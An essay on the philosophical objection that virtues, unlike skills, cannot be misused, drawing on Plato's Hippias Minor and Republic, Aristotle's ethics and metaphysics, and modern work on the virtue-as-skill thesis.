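# The misuse objection: can a virtue, like a skill, be used badly on purpose?

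## What the objection claims

The misuse objection is an argument against the claim that virtues, such as justice and kindness, are skills. A doctor who knows which drugs cure a disease, and at what dose, also knows which drugs kill. A doctor who uses this knowledge to poison a patient is wicked, but the murder gives no reason to doubt the doctor's medical skill. Justice does not seem open to this kind of misuse. A just person might use a reputation for honesty or knowledge of the law to forge a will, but it would be odd to say the person forged it out of justice. Philosophers who press the objection conclude that virtues are not skills.

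In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that whoever is best at preventing a disease is also best at creating one, and that a good keeper of anything is also a good thief. A just man is good at keeping money, so he must also be good at stealing it, and "the just man has turned out to be a thief". This conclusion is absurd, so the reasoning must contain a mistake. One possible mistake is the assumption that justice is a skill like guarding a camp, which can be used equally well for the opposite purpose.

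### Skill, virtue and practical wisdom

A skill (in Greek, *techne*) is a learned ability to bring about a certain kind of result flexibly and reliably. Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, adds that the result has to be fairly broad, so learning to speak a language counts but learning a single phrase does not. The usual examples are medicine, chess, tennis and building.

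A virtue is a lasting excellence of character that includes caring about the right things. Zagzebski (1996), in *Virtues of the Mind*, treats it as an excellence and a deep trait of the person. Her full definition, which Stichter quotes in *Virtue as a Skill*, requires both a characteristic motivation to produce a certain end and reliable success in producing it. On this definition, someone who longs to help but always blunders lacks the virtue of kindness, and so does someone who helps efficiently for selfish reasons. Since the definition includes motivation, it is unsurprising that virtues resist misuse. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether any skill could include a comparable motivation.

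Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is good judgement about what is worth pursuing in life and how to act on it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts it with good judgement about some particular matter, such as health or strength. Stichter describes an expert tennis player who comes across a car accident on the way to a match and stays to help, knowing she will miss the match. Her judgement that lives matter more than tennis draws on practical wisdom but does not make her better at tennis.

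Dougherty (2020), in *The Importance of Roles in the Skill Analogy*, finds wide agreement that virtue and skill both involve practical knowledge, can to some degree be taught, and take practice to acquire. The disagreement is over how far the resemblance goes, and Stichter sorts the answers into weak, moderate and strong.

Zagzebski holds the weak form. She denies that virtues are skills but associates them with skills, which supply the knowledge of how best to reach a virtue's goals. Aristotle holds the moderate form, on which virtue and skill share a structure but are not the same thing. People become builders by building and just by doing just acts, so how they learn a craft helps explain how they acquire a character. The strong form is the virtue-as-skill thesis, which claims that virtues are skills. Stichter defends it and counts Julia Annas as an ally. In *Virtue as a Skill* (1995),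 Annas traces the ancient interest in skill to its intellectual structure, meaning a grasp of a field's principles and an ability to justify particular actions by them. Annas is hard to place, since Dougherty puts this article in the strong camp but reads her later book *Intelligent Virtue* as defending only a likeness between virtue and skill.

### Three kinds of misuse

Philosophers use the word "misuse", or examples that suggest it, for several different things.

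Deliberate error is performing badly on purpose. Stichter's example is a chess master who throws a game as part of an illegal betting scheme. The losing move is bad by the standards of chess, and a spectator who didn't know about the bet would wrongly take the master for the weaker player. Stichter remarks that losing without making it obvious might take a high level of skill.

The poisoning doctor does nothing of the kind. The drug is the right one for the purpose, the dose is exact, and the patient dies as planned. Here a competent performance serves a bad end, a harmful goal, and the fault lies entirely in the goal. (One could object that medicine aims at health, so that by medicine's own standard the poisoner has failed on purpose, much as the chess master has. The usual description treats the doctor's skill as a mastery of drugs and bodies that can produce either result. How much a skill's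 own aim belongs to the skill is one of the things in dispute.)

Withheld effort means not using an ability, or using it half-heartedly. Stichter quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who points out that a listless effort at tennis does not count against a player's skill, but a listless effort to save someone's life does count against a person's character. Stichter adds that an expert who plays badly today because she isn't trying can prove her expertise in a proper match later. A half-hearted attempt at kindness is harder to make up for in this way, because the lack of commitment is itself the failing.

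A doctor who heals only for money fits none of these descriptions. The doctor makes no deliberate mistakes and holds nothing back, and the patients recover, which is what medicine is for, but the doctor has no concern for them. Stichter discusses the case as one that seems to separate virtue from skill, since a purely selfish motive would undermine a claim to kindness but appears not to affect surgical expertise. He then argues that the apparent difference disappears once we judge the doctor and not just the surgery. Either way, the supposed difference is about motive, and the doctor has not misused medicine. If the same doctor starts recommending expensive operations that patients do not need, and performs them expertly, the doctor is using competence for a bad end.

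The literature does not always separate these cases. Birondo's *Aristotle and Expertise* lists three situations that seem to count against a person's virtue but not against their skill: performing half-heartedly, acting for an inappropriate end or the wrong reason (for example, performing only for financial reward), and acting wrongly on purpose. The second category would cover the poisoner as well as the mercenary healer. These two are better kept separate, because someone could hold that real courage requires a decent motive for facing danger and still think that courageous people sometimes use their courage to do harm.

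### The argument in steps

Let M be the property that a quality has when a person can misuse it, in one of the ways just described, and have no less of it afterwards. The objection then runs:

1. Every skill has M.
2. No virtue has M.
3. Therefore no virtue is a skill.

The reasoning is valid, provided that M means the same kind of misuse throughout. It is easy to switch kinds by mistake. Suppose an author supports the claim about skills with the chess master, and the claim about virtues with the thought that justice never produces fraud. The first concerns deliberate error and the second concerns bad ends, so the conclusion does not follow. The objection contains three arguments of the same form, and each needs its own evidence for both premises.

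The premise about skills must cover every skill, because if even one sort of skill lacked M, virtues might be skills of that sort. An older argument fails because it lacks a universal premise. James Wallace argued that virtues are not skills because all virtues are valuable while not all skills are. Zagzebski, who does not want to defend the virtue-as-skill thesis, replied that this shows only that not every skill is a virtue, and that every virtue could still be a skill. Stichter makes the same point with music. Most skills are not musical, but playing the violin is still a skill.

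Critics therefore have to show that virtue has a feature no skill could have. Finding something special about virtue is not enough, since anything that belongs to a wider class has features that set it apart from the rest. Stichter accepts that whatever sets virtues apart from other skills must come from their connection with morality; otherwise the defender is just making exceptions to save the thesis. He concedes that the thesis would be in trouble if virtues turned out to be inborn or to come by luck.

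Even if the objection succeeds completely, it refutes only the strong form, which says that virtues are skills. Virtues could still resemble skills in many other ways. Aristotle, for example, relies on the comparison with builders to explain how people become just, but he also uses an argument of this type. He writes that in a skill the person who errs willingly is preferable, while in practical wisdom and the virtues the reverse is true, and he infers that practical wisdom is a virtue and not a skill. The objection also does not refute Zagzebski's weak form, which does not class virtues as skills.

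### What it means that no one can misuse a virtue

The premise about virtues sounds like a single claim, but people who assert it may have any of three things in mind.

They may mean that virtuous people never act badly. Taken literally, this is very demanding because it covers everything a person does. A kind person can be short with a colleague after a sleepless night, and a just judge can convict an innocent defendant on misleading evidence. Most writers also treat virtue as a matter of degree, so a good person can have lapses. The claim might hold for perfectly virtuous people, if there are any, but then it would have little bearing on the justice or kindness of anyone we know.

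A more modest claim is that bad acts never come from virtue. A just person may do wrong, but the cause is then something other than justice, such as fear, greed or a mistake about the facts. Thomas Aquinas reads a traditional definition this way, on which virtue is a good quality of the mind "which no one uses badly". *Definition of Virtue* recounts that Peter Lombard drew the wording from Augustine's works, and that Lombard's *Sentences* then served for centuries as the standard theology textbook. In *The Essence of a Virtue*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas considers the objection that many people are proud of their virtue, and so use it badly. He answers that a person can use virtue badly as an object of thought, by hating it or taking pride in it, but not as the source of an action, so that the virtue's own act would be bad. Aristotle's account of justice in *Book 5* of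 the *Ethics* supports the same reading, since he takes justice to be the state that makes people act justly and wish for what is just.

Finally, the premise may be a rule about words, that we never call a quality a virtue when it leads to a bad act. Philippa Foot comes close to this. In a passage from *Virtues and Vices* quoted in *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), she compares a murderer's courage to a poison that, in a particular case, does not act as a poison. She still calls his courage a virtue, but one that is "not operating as a virtue" in him. A pure naming rule would go further and not call his courage a virtue at all. This would make the premise true by definition, without showing anything about justice. A defender of the virtue-as-skill thesis could make the premise about skills false in the same way, by declining to call the poisoner's ability "medicine", and that would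 show nothing about medicine either.

The claim about where bad acts come from is thus the most promising of the three, but it supports only the version of the argument about bad ends. Suppose a just person cheats a business partner, knowingly and out of greed. The cheating did not come from justice, so Aquinas's principle stands. But this doesn't show that the cheat is any less just than before, which the version about deliberate error requires. Its defenders have to add that knowingly doing wrong counts in itself against a person's virtue. This is a weaker claim than that virtuous people never act badly, since a lapse could make someone less virtuous without destroying their virtue. The version about withheld effort requires a similar claim about not trying.

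### Which objections are about misuse

The misuse objection is one of several that philosophers have raised against comparing virtue to skill. Dougherty collects seven objections, four from Aristotle and three from recent writers, and observes that each assumes virtue has some feature that every skill lacks. He thinks all seven fail once we compare the virtuous person with someone who fills a role well, such as a good doctor, instead of with someone who merely has a skill.

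| Objection | Alleged difference | Relation to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary Mistakes | Deliberate mistakes count against virtue but not against skill | Deliberate error |
| No-Bad-Ends | People can turn a skill to bad ends, but not a virtue | Bad end |
| Capacity/Disposition | Virtue is a disposition to act well; skill is a mere capacity to do so | Withheld effort, and the root of the other two |
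| Practical Wisdom | Virtue requires practical wisdom; skill does not | Indirect |
| Action/Production | The virtuous act well for its own sake; the skilled act for the product | None: a point about motive |
| Firm Character | The virtuous act from a firm and unchanging character; the skilled do not | None: a point about stability |
| No-Vice-Analogue | Virtue has vice as its contrary; skill has only lack of skill | None: a point about opposites |

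The Capacity/Disposition Objection is the most fundamental. If a skill is only something a person can do, then its owner can leave it unused, do the job badly on purpose, or use it to cause harm, and still be skilled. Dougherty notes that the Voluntary Mistakes Objection relies on treating skill as a mere capacity. He says the same of the Firm Character Objection, though that objection concerns how steadily people act well under pressure, and a person can be unsteady without misusing anything.

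The Practical Wisdom Objection is a borderline case of the misuse objection. Stichter imagines an expert torturer, fully committed to the demands of the practice, who would realise, if he had practical wisdom, that he ought not to torture anyone. This suggests why virtue would avoid bad ends. But the objection is still a claim about what virtue requires, and someone could accept it while doubting that practical wisdom protects a person from every bad end.

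The mercenary healer falls under the Action/Production Objection, which Dougherty takes to include the general complaint that motives matter for virtue but not for skill.

An author can also accept one of the versions that concern misuse and reject another. Dougherty lists Zagzebski among those who make the Voluntary Mistakes Objection, and also, with Alasdair MacIntyre and Daniel Jacobson, among those who argue that virtues can have bad ends. These views are consistent. A brave criminal, if there can be such a person, would refute the claim that no one can turn a virtue to a bad end, but the chess master who loses on purpose would still illustrate a difference between skill and virtue.

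## Why a skill can be used in opposite ways

The claim that every skill can be misused goes back to Plato, who collected examples, and Aristotle, who tried to explain them. Most of the examples come from Plato's *Hippias Minor*, quoted here in Harold North Fowler's 1926 translation. Hippias, a travelling teacher who boasts of mastering many arts, has just lectured on Homer. He ranks the truthful Achilles above the wily Odysseus, who tells lies.

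Socrates objects with an example from arithmetic. If someone asked Hippias for three times seven hundred, he could deliberately give a false answer every time. A person who cannot calculate might try to lie and say 2,100 by accident. So the person with the most power to tell the truth about numbers also has the most power to lie about them, where having power means being able to do what one wishes when one wishes. The example works better for lies that have to be believable, since anyone can be reliably wrong by always answering "four". Hippias replies that Achilles, at least, spoke falsely without meaning to. Socrates then asks whether people who go wrong on purpose are better or worse than those who can't help it.

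### The runner, the archer and the doctor

Socrates starts with running, where he judges how well people run by their speed. Hippias agrees that, of two people who run slowly, the one who does so on purpose is the better runner. Suppose both take two minutes to run a lap, one flat out and the other holding back. Only the one holding back could have run faster. Socrates still calls running slowly in a race bad and disgraceful, but he says that the good runner does it willingly and the bad runner unwillingly.

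Socrates then gives the examples of a wrestler who falls and a voice that sings out of tune, both on purpose. Hippias would rather own feet that limp only when he wants them to, and a rudder that steers badly only when the helmsman means it to. Socrates next turns from bodies and tools to minds, starting with the archer's. A mind that misses the target on purpose is better for archery than one that does so by accident. In medicine, the mind that harms patients' bodies on purpose is "the more scientific". Socrates extends the point to the lyre, the flute and all the other arts and sciences.

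Hannan (2021), in *The Socratic Paradoxes and Plato's Epistemology*, stresses that "better" in each case means better in that domain. A runner who loses for a bribe may be corrupt but is still a better runner than someone who loses because they are too slow. Hippias makes the same qualification when he agrees to the point about runners but adds "in running".

The runner and the archer fail by the standards of their own activity, so they are examples of deliberate error. The doctor is harder to classify, because a doctor who harms on purpose might be botching a treatment or skillfully poisoning someone, and Socrates does not say which he means. Since he describes the whole list as cases of going wrong, the list supports the claim about deliberate error much better than the claim about bad ends.

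### Where the argument needs virtue to be a skill

When Socrates asks whether our own souls are also better if they do wrong on purpose, Hippias protests that this would be terrible. Socrates answers with an argument about justice:

1. Justice is a power, or knowledge, or both.
2. So the more powerful and wiser soul is the more just.
3. In every kind of action, the more powerful and wiser soul is the better one, and is more able to do both fine and disgraceful things.
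4. When it does disgraceful things, it does them willingly, through power and skill.
5. To do injustice is to do something bad.
6. So the better soul, whenever it does injustice, does it willingly, and the worse soul does it unwillingly.
7. A good person is a person with a good soul.
8. So the person who willingly does wrong, "if there be such a man", is the good person.

Hippias says he cannot agree. Socrates replies that he cannot agree with himself either, and the dialogue ends there.

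The move from step 1 to step 2 assumes that virtue is a skill. A just person may well have certain abilities and knowledge, but Socrates can conclude that more power and wisdom make a soul more just only if justice consists entirely in an ability. Step 3 also requires this ability to be of the same sort as archery or medicine. If justice is partly a matter of wanting other people to get what they are owed, a soul could be very capable without being just, and we could not infer from archers how a just person does wrong. The phrase "in every kind of action" in step 3 hides the same assumption, because Socrates has surveyed bodies, tools and arts, and he can add just actions to the list only if they come from something similar.

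Hannan observes that Socrates calls justice *episteme* (knowledge) when he says what it is, but switches to *techne* (skill) when he describes the soul that does injustice willingly. Hannan takes this as a sign that Plato was reluctant to treat justice as an ordinary craft. Weiss (1981), in *Ὁ Ἀγαθός as ὁ Δυνατός in the Hippias Minor* (roughly, "the good man as the able man"), sees no change of meaning, because Socrates also uses *episteme* for Hippias's crafts earlier in the dialogue. That earlier usage makes it risky to infer much from a single change of wording.

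### The guard who is also a thief

The argument from guarding to stealing in Plato's *Republic*, Book I concerns a different kind of misuse, though it looks similar. Polemarchus defends the poet Simonides' saying that justice is giving everyone their due, and takes it to mean helping friends and harming enemies. Socrates treats justice as an art and asks what it is useful for. A doctor is best placed to help friends and harm enemies when they are ill, and a ship's pilot when they are at sea. After several failed suggestions about what justice is useful for in peacetime, Polemarchus settles on keeping deposited money safe.

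Socrates uses three examples to argue that someone good at keeping money safe is also good at stealing it. The boxer who is best at landing a blow is also best at guarding against one, the person best at preventing a disease can also pass it on undetected, and a good guardian of an army is also good at stealing the enemy's plans. Faced with the conclusion that the just man is a thief, Polemarchus says he no longer knows what he meant.

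Weiss notes that the argument in the *Republic* parallels the one in the *Hippias Minor*, since both treat justice as a craft and end in paradox. But unlike the slow runner, the person who spreads a disease undetected makes no mistake, and the infection takes hold as planned. The *Republic* therefore gives an example of a skill used perfectly for a bad end, which the running and archery examples did not.

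As a general rule, though, the claim that the best guard is the best thief is too strong. A goalkeeper who is very good at stopping penalties may be bad at taking them. The misuse objection needs only the weaker claim that a guard learns things a thief could use, such as when the watch changes and which lock is weak. Socrates also moves quickly from saying that the just man is *able* to steal to calling him "a kind of thief", but someone can know how to rob a strongroom without ever wanting to.

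Soon afterwards Socrates argues the opposite. He says that musicians cannot use music to make people unmusical, and riding masters cannot use horsemanship to make people bad riders, any more than heat can chill. Likewise, just people cannot use justice to make others unjust. But if a doctor can use medicine to spread disease, a music teacher should be able to use a trained ear to ruin a pupil's. Plato does not explain how the two claims about skill fit together.

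### What Plato may have meant

The conclusion of the *Hippias Minor* has embarrassed many readers, and Hannan reports that a few scholars tried to remove the dialogue from Plato's works because of it. (Aristotle mentions it, which makes this very hard to maintain.)

A natural response is to read the argument as a reduction to absurdity. The good person cannot be the one who does wrong on purpose, so one of the premises must be false, most obviously the comparison of justice with skill. Weiss reports that Theodor Gomperz took the dialogue to reduce to absurdity the idea that action involves only knowledge and not also the choice of ends. Hannan objects that Socrates himself proposes that justice is a power or knowledge, and thinks that Plato would have given the proposal to Hippias if he had wanted to refute it. This isn't decisive, since Socrates also introduces the comparison with the arts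 in the *Republic*, and then uses it to embarrass Polemarchus. Whatever Plato intended, a philosopher today can use the argument as a reduction to absurdity, and someone who presses the misuse objection does much the same.

Other scholars think the argument depends on two senses of "good" and "better". In the notes to a translation of *Hippias Minor*, Ruden says that Plato "pulls a fast one" with these words. The Greek *agathos*, usually translated "good", more often meant noble, brave or skilful in Plato's time than morally good. On this reading, Hippias agrees that the deliberate wrongdoer is better, meaning more capable, and then finds he has agreed that the wrongdoer is a better person. J. J. Mulhern, one of several earlier critics Weiss discusses, distinguishes words for what someone is able to do from words for how someone typically behaves. Someone with the power to do wrong may be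 better in ability, but is probably not better in character if they normally wish to do wrong.

Weiss denies that the argument equivocates. R. G. Hoerber had claimed that only one of the two Greek words for "better", *beltion*, carries a moral meaning, and Weiss replies that Socrates applies that word to instruments too. Weiss adds that the final step doesn't need a moral sense of "good", because Socrates has named justice as the thing the good man is good *at*. This makes the argument valid, but if a good person is good at justice in the way a good archer is good at archery, then virtue is a skill, which is the point in dispute. Anyone who thinks that being good involves more than being good at something will still want to say that the argument changed the subject, or will reject its first two steps.

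Callard (2022), in *Being Good at Being Bad*, thinks Socrates is serious when he claims that, in any activity that can go well or badly, people who break its norms on purpose are better at it than people who break them by accident. An expert archer can make sure she misses, whereas a novice who is trying to miss may hit the target. Callard denies that Socrates relies uncritically on the comparison with crafts. In her view, he has found something that archery and justice share because both have standards, and his ethics is therefore about having the power to act well, not about exercising it.

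This reading threatens the premise about virtues but not the premise about skills. If Socrates is right, just people too can do wrong on purpose and be no less just, so the contrast between skill and virtue disappears. Hippias objects early on that the law, like ordinary opinion, is much harsher on people who do harm deliberately than on those who do it unwittingly. Someone who accepts Socrates's conclusion has to say either that this practice is mistaken or that it is based on something other than how just a person is.

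Hannan takes that complaint as seriously as Socrates's argument. Socrates says that he goes back and forth, and Hannan infers that Socrates finds something true on both sides. Deliberate wrongdoers are better in many domains, and we are more lenient towards people who do injustice unwillingly. Both can be true if no one does injustice willingly, which is close to a thesis Socrates defends in other dialogues. Many interpreters take "if there be such a man" as a hint that Socrates already believes this and is not serious about the argument. Hannan thinks instead that the puzzle gives Socrates a reason to start believing it.

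Two other dialogues offer some support. In the *Apology*, Socrates argues that people who do wrong unwillingly need private instruction, not a trial. This suggests that trials are for people who do wrong willingly, and so that he thinks such people exist. In the *Crito*, he wishes that the majority could do the greatest evils, because then they could also do the greatest good. This second remark suggests that Plato did not invent the link between opposite abilities just to tease Hippias.

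Hannan's solution needs an explanation of why no one does injustice willingly. If no one does, then "whoever does injustice willingly is good" is true only because it describes nobody, and "whoever does injustice willingly is wicked" is true for the same reason. Hannan argues that mere power cannot explain why no one does, since the power to tell the truth is also the power to lie. Ordinary craft knowledge cannot explain it either. Plato would need a stronger kind of knowledge, one that rules out willing injustice, and the *Hippias Minor* does not say what it would be.

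### Aristotle's two-way powers

These readings differ about justice, but not about the runner and the archer. Plato does not explain why learning to do something should also make a person able to do the opposite. Aristotle takes up this question in Book IX of the *Metaphysics*, where he begins by distinguishing two sorts of power. A hot thing can only heat, whereas medicine is a two-way power because it "can produce both disease and health".

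According to Aristotle, a skill can be used in opposite ways because it depends on a rational account (*logos*) of what it deals with, and the same account explains both a thing and its absence. Suppose health is a proper balance of hot and cold, and of wet and dry, in the body. A doctor who understands this already understands disease as the loss of that balance. Fire heats without understanding anything, so it can't also cool.

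Aristotle adds that the account does not explain health and disease "in the same way". It is primarily an account of health, and it explains disease only as the absence of health. One could not start with disease and work back to health, just as one could not explain a hole in a roof to someone who did not know what a roof was.

If medicine can produce either health or disease, something must determine which one a doctor produces. In a later chapter of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that a power without reason must act when it meets something it can act on in the right conditions, as a flame must burn dry straw. If medicine worked like this, a doctor who met a patient would have to produce health and disease at the same time, which is impossible. Aristotle concludes that desire or choice determines the result. When the doctor decisively wants one of the two, and the patient is present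 and in a suitable condition, the doctor will bring it about. Wanting both at once would not produce both, because medicine is not a power to produce them together.

The same explanation applies when a skilled person withholds effort. A doctor who is asleep or on holiday is still a doctor. In *De Anima*, his work on the soul, Aristotle observes that a person with medical knowledge is not necessarily healing anyone, which shows that knowledge alone does not cause action.

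Aristotle's explanation may not account for every skill. It depends on the doctor's grasp of what health is, and many skilled people have no such account of what they do. A runner, for example, can slow down on purpose without a theory of speed. The *Hippias Minor* explains such cases better by saying that a skilled person controls the result and can therefore choose a worse one. Even in medicine, a doctor who wanted to cause disease would have to know not only what disease is but also what particular treatments do to particular bodies.

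### One drug, two outcomes

Suppose a doctor has a drug that slows the heart. A certain dose restores a racing heart to its normal rhythm, and five times that dose stops it. The doctor knows both doses, and also knows that frail patients need less, that the drug takes an hour to work, and that nausea is the first sign of an overdose.

The doctor can use each piece of this knowledge either to heal the patient or to kill them. The healing dose is one measure and the lethal dose is five, and both are lower if the patient is frail. A doctor who wants to heal stays for the hour and gives no more if nausea appears, while one who wants to kill uses the hour to be seen somewhere else and adds something to settle the stomach so that no one notices the warning sign. The healing part cannot be taught by itself, because knowing how much is safe means knowing how much is too much. Doctors trained without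 the facts about overdose, in the hope that they could not poison anyone, would poison patients by accident.

So even if we knew everything the doctor knows, we couldn't tell whether the patient will live without also knowing what the doctor wants. The doctor may also have an aim other than curing or killing. A doctor paid by the visit might give half a dose, knowing it is too little, to make the illness last. Baker (2020), in *Aristotle on the Nature and Politics of Medicine*, mentions this sort of delay as one way people who care only about money might distort medicine.

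Baker also argues that a two-way power need not be neutral. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle says that medicine produces health in accordance with its nature and disease contrary to its nature. Baker distinguishes three uses of the art. A doctor can use it to produce health, which is its proper use. A doctor can also use it to produce something that is neither health nor disease, such as pleasure or supposed beauty, which is incidental to medicine but not contrary to it. Finally, a doctor can use it to produce disease, which is contrary to the nature of the art even if the patient asks for it and would be better off ill.

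This suggests a way to reconcile Socrates's two claims about skill in the *Republic*. A music teacher who sets out to ruin a pupil's ear relies on musical knowledge, so in one sense music makes the pupil unmusical. But the teacher is using that knowledge against the purpose of teaching music, so Socrates can also say that, in another sense, music never makes a pupil unmusical.

This inner direction of a skill does not stop anyone from misusing it, though defenders of the virtue-as-skill thesis may hope to build on it. Baker points out that having the art of medicine does not imply an intention to heal, or to use the art at all. The Hippocratic Oath, the ancient pledge for doctors, includes a promise to give no deadly drug, even on request. Baker thinks Aristotle would have seen the oath as a way for doctors to guard their art against distortion. There would be little point in swearing it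 if learning medicine already made a person unable to break it.

If justice were a power of this kind, someone who knew exactly what each person is owed could use that knowledge either to pay in full or to cheat by an amount too small to notice. Which they did would depend on a further desire. Two people with the same knowledge would then be equally just, even if one wanted to pay and the other to cheat. Neither Hippias nor Aristotle could accept this. Aristotle held that states of character differ from skills in this respect.

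## Why a virtue is said to work only one way

In Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle defines justice as the state that makes people act justly and wish for what is just, and says that such states differ from sciences. A single science covers a pair of opposites, as medicine covers health and disease, but a settled state (*hexis*) does not produce the results of its opposite. His example is health, which never makes anyone do "the opposite of healthy", and we say that a man walks healthily when he walks as a healthy man would.

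Socrates compared justice to medicine, but Aristotle compares it to health, the condition that medicine studies. A doctor who knows what health is also knows what disease is, but a healthy person is not also ill. Aristotle says that we often recognise a state from its contrary, so if good condition is firm flesh, bad condition must be flabby flesh. Likewise, anyone who studies justice will also learn about injustice, but studying justice is not the same as being just.

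A healthy person can still limp on purpose, and Hippias preferred feet that limp only when their owner wants them to. Aristotle would presumably say that the fake limp comes from a wish to deceive, and that healthy legs only make it possible. That sounds right, but when a doctor poisons someone, the poisoning likewise comes from a wish to kill, and medicine only makes it possible. So the comparison with health alone does not separate justice from medicine, since neither health nor medicine includes any particular wish. Justice differs from both because Aristotle has defined it as including a wish for what is just.

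Aristotle's defence of teaching persuasive speaking supports the same conclusion. He considers the complaint that an unfair speaker can do great harm, and replies that this is true of every good thing except virtue, and most of all of the most useful things, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. He therefore accepts that people can misuse health, which is his model of a one-way state in the *Ethics*. The two remarks are consistent, because health never produces an unhealthy walk but can help a burglar climb. A quality that can't produce its own opposite can still serve a bad end. Aristotle needs some further reason for making virtue an exception, and he doesn't give one in that passage.

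Calling virtue a *hexis* (state) does not explain why it works only one way either, since Aristotle uses the same word in Book VI when he defines skill as "a reasoned state of capacity to make". If virtue works only one way, this must be because of the kind of state it is.

### What a just person is able to do

A just person can still hit someone. Later in Book V, Aristotle discusses people who think that being just is easy because acting unjustly is in their power. He says it is easy to wound another man, sleep with a neighbour's wife or hand over a bribe, but it is not easy to do these things from a particular state of character, and we cannot do so at will. A just official could take a bribe, but he could not decide to act from a settled unjust character, because he does not have one.

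People also infer that a just man is even more capable of unjust acts than an unjust man, and that a brave man could throw away his shield and run whichever way he liked. Socrates argued something very close to this against Hippias. Aristotle does not dispute that the brave man could drop the shield, but he says that doing so is cowardly only when it results from a certain state of character. He compares this with medicine, which consists in using or withholding the knife in a certain way. Anyone can know that honey, wine and hellebore (a plant the Greeks used as a purgative) are remedies, but a physician knows how to give them, to whom and when.

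In the chapters just before this, Aristotle uses "acting unjustly" more loosely. A man who commits adultery out of passion, knowing who the woman is, acts unjustly but is not an unjust man, and someone can steal without being a thief. Aristotle grades injuries by the state of mind of the person who causes them. A man who throws something meaning only to prick, but wounds instead, has made a mistake or had an accident. Knowingly harming someone in anger, without deliberating, is an act of injustice, but only harm done by deliberate choice shows that the person is unjust.

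On Aristotle's scheme, a man can do someone a real injustice in anger and still be just, but a man who coolly plans a fraud is not just. This gives some support to the claim that deliberate wrongdoing counts against a person's virtue, although Aristotle does not explain why a single planned fraud should outweigh years of fair dealing. He comes closest in Book VI, where he says that choice requires a moral state because it combines reasoning with desire.

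In Book VI, Aristotle also gives a reason for his view that willing error is worse in practical wisdom, though preferable in a skill. He says that pleasure and pain can ruin judgements about what to do, because someone corrupted by pleasure no longer sees what he ought to aim at, but they do not distort the judgement that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles. A person who willingly does wrong may therefore have lost sight of the right end, whereas an archer who misses on purpose still knows where the target is. This reason does not cover people who see clearly what they should do and then do something else.

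### Misspelling on purpose

Aristotle argues the point more fully at the start of the last book of the *Eudemian Ethics*, a treatise that covers much the same ground as the *Nicomachean* and shares three books with it. Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics Book 8* (1981) gives that book in H. Rackham's translation.

He begins by distinguishing ways of using a thing. We can use an eye to see, which is its natural purpose, or squint so that one object looks like two. Squinting misuses the eye but still uses it as an eye. Selling or eating an eye would be only an incidental use, since we could do the same with a fig.

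Knowledge can be misused in the same way. Someone who can spell may misspell a word on purpose, and Aristotle calls this using "knowledge as ignorance". He compares it to dancing girls who use their feet as hands and their hands as feet, which Rackham explains as standing on their hands and waving their feet in the air. Deliberate misspelling is like seeing double rather than selling the eye, because the writer uses knowledge of the correct spelling to be sure of getting the word wrong.

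If all the virtues are forms of knowledge, as Socrates thought, then a person could use justice to act unjustly, as the speller uses knowledge to make the mistakes of an ignorant person. Aristotle says that if this is impossible, the virtues cannot be forms of knowledge. The inference is valid, but he does not argue that using justice this way is impossible. He seems to expect his readers to find the idea absurd, as Hippias did.

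Aristotle then adds a qualification, which is clearer in Brad Inwood and Raphael Woolf's translation, Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics* (2012). No one can be ignorant on the basis of knowledge. The speller only makes the mistake an ignorant person would make, while knowing the correct spelling. In the same way, no one acting from justice will act as though from injustice.

The speller who writes "recieve" is not ignorant, and the just man of Book V who wounds his neighbour in anger is not unjust. They are alike in this respect, and they differ only if a misspelling can come from knowledge of spelling but a wound cannot come from justice. Aristotle asks us to grant this difference, but the spelling example gives us no reason to believe it.

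### What could turn wisdom against itself

When he turns to practical wisdom, Aristotle does offer an argument. If practical wisdom were knowledge, people could act foolishly out of wisdom, making the same mistakes as a fool. And if there were only one way to use a thing as the thing it is, these people would be acting wisely while behaving like fools. In his notes to Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics* (2011), the translator Anthony Kenny takes this as a reduction to absurdity of two assumptions that Aristotle rejects: that wisdom is the same as knowledge, and that each thing has only one use as itself. (Rackham makes Aristotle say "since wisdom is knowledge". Inwood and Woolf have "if", which fits better with the end of the chapter, where Aristotle denies it.)

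Aristotle says that when someone misuses an ordinary kind of knowledge, a higher kind has diverted it. If a general orders a doctor to make prisoners ill, for example, the general's expertise directs the doctor's. But practical wisdom is the highest kind, so no other knowledge or intelligence can divert it. Virtue of character can't divert it either, because practical wisdom uses virtue as a ruler uses a subject. Kenny finds this surprising, because elsewhere Aristotle describes the two as partners.

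The remaining possibility is appetite. When people lack self-control, a strong desire makes them reason to the opposite conclusion, and perhaps a strong enough desire could do the same to practical wisdom. Aristotle replies that if bad appetites can make a wise mind foolish, good appetites should be able to make a foolish mind wise, and people could then act wisely out of folly. He finds this absurd and says that we never see it in other cases. Self-indulgence can corrupt a doctor's medical knowledge, for example, but moderation does not give medical knowledge to someone who has none.

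The weak step in this argument is the demand for symmetry, that if a vice such as greed can corrupt practical wisdom, a virtue such as generosity must be able to create it. In Aristotle's own medical example, vice can spoil the knowledge but virtue can't supply it. Practical wisdom might work the same way. If so, it could be misused, but no one would ever act wisely out of folly.

Aristotle seems to answer that goodness is more powerful than badness, so it should be able to change a person's reason if badness can. As evidence, he says that the just man "is capable of all that the unjust man is", because ability includes inability. But this concerns how many things a person can do, not whether reason or appetite would win if they came into conflict.

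Aristotle concludes that people are wise and good at the same time, and that mixed conditions, such as a wise mind with corrupt appetites, belong to some other sort of person. On this view, nothing diverts practical wisdom, because anyone whose appetites could divert it does not have it. He agrees with Socrates that nothing is mightier than wisdom, but says Socrates was wrong to think it was scientific knowledge, because wisdom is a virtue and "another kind of cognition".

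Scholars disagree about the wording of this chapter and its place in the treatise. Bogoiu's *Aristotle's Treatment of φρόνησις in Eudemian Ethics, VIII, 1* calls the passage on practical wisdom "highly corrupted". The manuscripts contain disjointed letters at the point where desire turns reason round. Kenny omits them, along with the Oxford editors' attempt to reconstruct the text, and takes Aristotle to mean that virtue and error swap roles. Rackham translates the same sentence as a question. The earlier argument about spelling and justice is more certain, since Rackham differs from Inwood and Woolf there mainly over details, such as whether Aristotle mentions someone twisting a hand out of place before he mentions the dancers.

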